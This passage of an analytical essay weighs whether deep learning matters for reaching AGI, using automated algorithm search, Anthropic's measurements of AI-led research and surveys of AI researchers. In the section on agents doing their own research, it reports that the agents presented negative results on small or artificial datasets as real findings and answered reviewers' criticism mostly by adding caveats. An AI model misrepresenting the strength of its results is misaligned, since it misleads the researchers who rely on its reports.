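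Automatic search can sometimes find learning rules as well as better settings. In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google evolved programs from basic mathematical operations, with no neural networks built in, and the search rediscovered small networks trained by backpropagation. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a computer discover a new reinforcement-learning rule for training deep networks, which outperformed the best human-designed rules on Atari games. Neither search found a different kind of algorithm.

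The need for a score is probably the greatest obstacle. An early version of the right algorithm would probably lose to a well-tuned Transformer on almost any existing test, as neural networks often lost to simpler methods in the 1990s. A search that keeps whatever scores best would discard the right algorithm. One remedy is to test only for the missing ability. Byrnes's question of whether a frozen student keeps improving after its teacher's record ends would make such a test, because a computer can check the answer. But someone still has to know which ability is missing, and people who disagree about AGI disagree about that.

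### Agents that do their own research

A researcher doesn't always have a score to aim for. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, therefore gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra money for computing and full web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then marked the results as conference reviewers would.

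The agents completed all the engineering without help, but both papers failed clearly, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents chose directions close to those of the human researchers, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. Automatic reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

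When one experiment was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, the model failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and had their own answers in mind. But the agents were bad at deciding what evidence would settle a question and when to abandon an approach, and someone looking for a new kind of algorithm needs both skills more than most researchers do.

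Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports a similar division within the company. In one test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

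Anthropic concedes that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals. It responds that ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That may be true of language models, but it is a weaker answer to someone who thinks AGI depends on one of the rare ideas. Anthropic also says that a successor to the Transformer might be necessary if progress stalls.

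Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index in September 2026 of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work without human involvement in any of the areas measured.

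Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of letting AI judge AI's work. The 26% figure also doesn't show which tasks Claude leads, and all of them could be work on improving Transformers.

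The effect on speed seems smaller than these figures suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company thought AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Work that AI can't speed up soon dominates the total. If AI makes a share f of a project k times faster, the project takes

(1 − f) + f/k

of its former time. Suppose that k is 10, and that AI can speed up 80% of the engineering of a new algorithm but only 30% of the search for it. The engineering then takes 28% of its former time, so Byrnes's three to six years shrink to between 10 and 20 months. A search that would have lasted ten years still lasts more than seven. These shares are guesses, but the evidence from Kirgis and Anthropic supports the direction of the difference.

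A bigger effect would require feedback, in which better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Suppose each improvement leads to another one m times as large. If m is 0.5, a first gain of 10% leads to further gains of 5%, 2.5% and so on, and the total never exceeds 20%. If m is 1 or more, the total keeps growing for as long as m stays there. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining. Even if it becomes self-sustaining, it could at first produce only better language models. The feedback would help find an unrelated algorithm once those models were good enough at choosing research directions, and by then they might be close to AGI themselves.

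### Money and people drawn away from other ideas

Success with language models could also delay a different algorithm. Students who want jobs, access to computers and published papers have good reasons to study Transformers. Similarly, few people worked on neural networks in the 1970s, when symbolic AI received most of the money. Industry produced more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the training code or the size of several of their largest systems. Engineering knowledge that a company keeps secret carries over only to its own projects.

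The number of people working on alternatives to deep learning can grow even as their share of the field shrinks. If the number of AI researchers grows tenfold while the share working on alternatives drops from 20% to 5%, the number working on alternatives still grows by a factor of 2.5. The share would have to drop below 2% for that number to fall. AMI Labs and Ndea both raised money from investors who were probably more willing to bet on AI because of language models, but both companies still use deep learning. Approaches that don't use deep learning, such as Monty and AXIOM, have gained much less.

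AI agents that write code may help small research groups most. Until recently, a team of seven with an unusual theory of the cortex had to write all its own simulations, without the ready-made software that users of deep networks can download. If an agent can now do that engineering in days, the team can test more of its ideas. Large laboratories have the same agents but will mostly use them to improve their existing products.

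## What surveys of researchers show

Researchers who work on language models don't necessarily expect them to become AGI. Critics often cite a survey in which 76% of the AI researchers who answered doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The figure is accurate, but it concerns whether scaling is sufficient. Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers on whether deep learning is irrelevant to AGI.

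### The AAAI survey

The 76% comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society based in Washington. AAAI (2025) ran the survey for a report on the future of AI research, which a panel of 24 researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked or studied mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research. About 20% were students, and 53% came from North America.

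Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, quotes the AAAI report's finding that 76% of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" either "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The report puts those phrases in quotation marks, so they are probably the questionnaire's wording.

The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% (about 260 people) chose reasoning, and 31% (about 150) chose embodied AI, such as robots. If AGI attracted a similar share, the 76% would be roughly 110 to 200 people. AAAI warns that the respondents on embodied AI were self-selected, and those on AGI may have been too.

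### What the question measured

AAAI was asking whether making present methods bigger is enough to reach AGI without new ideas. It comments that respondents seem to doubt whether current paradigms are "sufficient". Francesca Rossi, who led the panel, similarly says in IBM's *Beyond big models* that models must understand as well as predict to get anywhere near AGI.

AAAI's 76% figure combines three groups who should all answer "unlikely": people who expect deep learning to do everything after a few more breakthroughs, as Hinton did in 2020; people who want to join networks to symbolic methods; and people who think an AGI would contain no deep network at all. If everyone answered consistently, the share who hold the middle view could be anything from 0 to 76%.

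"Unlikely" also covers a wide range of probabilities. Suppose the 76% gave scaling a 15% chance of succeeding on average, and everyone else gave it 60%. The average over the whole group would be 0.76 × 0.15 + 0.24 × 0.6, or about 26%, even though a large majority called success unlikely.

The phrase "current AI approaches" is also ambiguous. One respondent might have been thinking of GPT-3's training on text, and another of language models that learn from checkable tasks and use tools, so two people with the same opinion could have given different answers.

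Journalists then changed the question. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* and Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* both narrow it to language models. The Live Science article also turns a doubt about scaling into something close to the weak version. According to Gizmodo, hundreds of researchers think the field is pursuing AGI the wrong way. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, first published by Nature in November 2025, describes the question as whether neural networks alone will be enough. That is still about insufficiency, but it covers networks that nobody has designed yet, whereas AAAI asked about current approaches.

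### Symbolic methods

AAAI also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require. The middle row below is the difference between two of AAAI's published figures.

| Minimum share of symbolic techniques | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | 38.2% |
| At least 50% but under 75% | 37.0% |
| 75% or more | 24.8% |

More than 60% of respondents want a system that is at least half symbolic. About 75% of these respondents set the minimum symbolic share below 75%, which leaves considerable room for learned networks. Hybrids therefore seem popular, and there is no sign that many researchers want to exclude deep learning. In the same part of the survey, 76.9% rated the integration of learning and reasoning as very important (6 or 7 on a scale of 7).

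The percentages are hard to interpret because AAAI doesn't explain in its published results how to measure the symbolic share of a system. For example, AlphaProof combines a neural network with Lean, so its symbolic share depends on whether we count lines of code, computation, or how badly the system would do without each part.

Answers to other questions showed support for new neural network designs. Among respondents who answered about factual accuracy, 73% thought research on such designs was important, compared with 70% for external fact-checking tools. On trustworthiness, 77% wanted new designs and 61% wanted to replace networks with models that people can understand. These questions were about reliability, so a respondent could want better networks for today's products and still think neural networks had no place in an AGI.

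In an example from Scientific American, the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao combined a neural network that recognised objects with a symbolic program that answered questions about how they were arranged. She says a network alone would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid needs a tenth as many, and reaches 92% with a hundredth as many. The task suits symbolic methods because "behind" and "green" have fairly clear rules. Sutton told Nature that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is "probably a mistake", and LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn. AAAI dates from when symbolic AI dominated the field, so its members may favour symbolic methods more than AI researchers in general do.

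### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Salvaggio cites the 76% as a reason to think AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. That conclusion also depends on the missing ideas taking a long time to find, and AAAI did not mention time in its question about scaling. In other surveys, researchers have been asked for dates.

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey used two definitions of human-level AI, according to VentureBeat. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that they can do every occupation better and more cheaply. In September 2026, AI Impacts published a fourth survey, which 1,580 people had answered in December 2024.

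The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts. It also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers given from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

| Question | Date of answers | Year by which the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: machines can do every task | October 2023 | 2047 |
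| AI Impacts: machines can do every occupation | October 2023 | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, fourth survey: human-level AI | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: most panelists agree that AGI exists | April and May 2026 | 2050 (if it happens before 2100) |

AI Impacts collected its fourth survey while AAAI's panel was at work, so the two can be compared roughly. Suppose both surveys had asked the same people about the same kind of AI, and that the 50% chance of human-level AI by 2042 is an average over respondents, as AI Impacts' earlier estimates were. Even if the 24% who didn't doubt scaling were all certain of human-level AI by then, the other 76% would have to give it an average chance of (0.50 − 0.24)/0.76, or 34%. The people and the definitions were different, but the comparison suggests that many researchers who doubt scaling think human-level AI could well arrive within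 20 years, presumably because they expect someone to find new ideas.

### How definitions and dates change the answers

The two AI Impacts definitions should give nearly the same date, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation too. Yet respondents gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. The word "occupation" may have made them think of a whole job with its responsibilities, or of how slowly employers change. People can therefore quote the same survey to show that experts think AGI is near or that they think it is far off.

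The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale, outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote describes a higher standard, which is to beat the best human performance on most such tasks. The forecast is for the year when most panelists will agree that such a system exists, which could be later than the year it first does. By contrast, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that AI has already reached human level.

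The 2050 date also depends on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. On the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, which implies an overall chance of roughly one in three by 2046, 20 years after the survey. These figures are approximate because medians don't combine exactly. One in three is still well above the 20% calculated earlier for an imagined sceptic who was 80% sure deep learning is irrelevant.

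Opinions also change quickly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that the forecast date for machines doing every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047, and the date for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. The two surveys were fourteen months apart, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that time. The answers from December 2024 were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. AAAI's respondents likewise judged "current" approaches before language models could learn the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

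The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In the spring 2026 survey, for example, experts forecast the length of METR software task that a model could complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert gave 2030 as the year by which a model would have an even chance of reaching eight hours. At the slower of the two doubling rates that METR had measured for its 50% horizon, going from three hours to eight would take about nine months.

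If experts underestimate how quickly AI will progress on benchmarks, their dates for AGI may also be too late, but only if benchmark progress leads towards AGI. Someone who believes that deep learning's successes provide no evidence about AGI can correct the benchmark forecasts without changing their AGI date.

### People the surveys leave out

No survey seems to have asked neuroscientists or cognitive scientists whether deep learning is relevant to AGI, although several critics expect the missing ideas to come from those fields. In 2025 Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists about memory. About 70% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, but this doesn't show which learning rule sets the strengths.

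Of the AI researchers who answered the AAAI's questions about embodied AI, 80% agreed that ideas about embodiment from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy would help. Few of them can believe the strong version in its practical sense, though people who choose that topic probably like those fields more than their colleagues do.

A survey can measure how common an opinion is, but a majority can be wrong. A survey of AI researchers in 1975 would probably have found that most thought neural networks had little future. Expert opinion is still some evidence, particularly for outsiders who can't judge the arguments themselves. But 475 responses are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because researchers read the same papers and talk to one another, so their judgements are far from independent.

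### A question that would separate the versions

A better survey would define AGI and ask for probabilities. After the definition, it could continue:

"Suppose that people one day build an AGI. What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that its performance will depend on at least one specific procedure for learning, inference or planning that already occurs in:

1. GPT-3, AlphaGo or systems like them?
2. any form of deep learning, including the systems in question 1?
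3. any current research, including deep learning, other AI research and neuroscience?"

Subtracting each answer from 100% gives the respondent's credence in the weak, middle and strong versions, in the shared-algorithm sense. Each answer should be at least as high as the one before, so the researchers could spot people who had misread the question. "Specific" should exclude descriptions as general as "compares several options", or everyone would answer close to 100%. Asking about GPT-3 and AlphaGo separately would also help.

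The other two senses need separate questions. For evidence, the survey could ask how much respondents would change their predicted date for AGI if deep learning stopped improving next year. For practical help, it could ask whether AGI would come sooner, later or at the same time if all work on deep learning ended today. A last question should repeat AAAI's but ask for a probability instead of an answer such as "unlikely".

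Someone who gives scaling alone a 10% chance of producing AGI would belong to AAAI's 76%. But if they answered 60%, 85% and 95% to the three numbered questions, they would give the weak version a 40% chance of being true, the middle version 15% and the strong version 5%.
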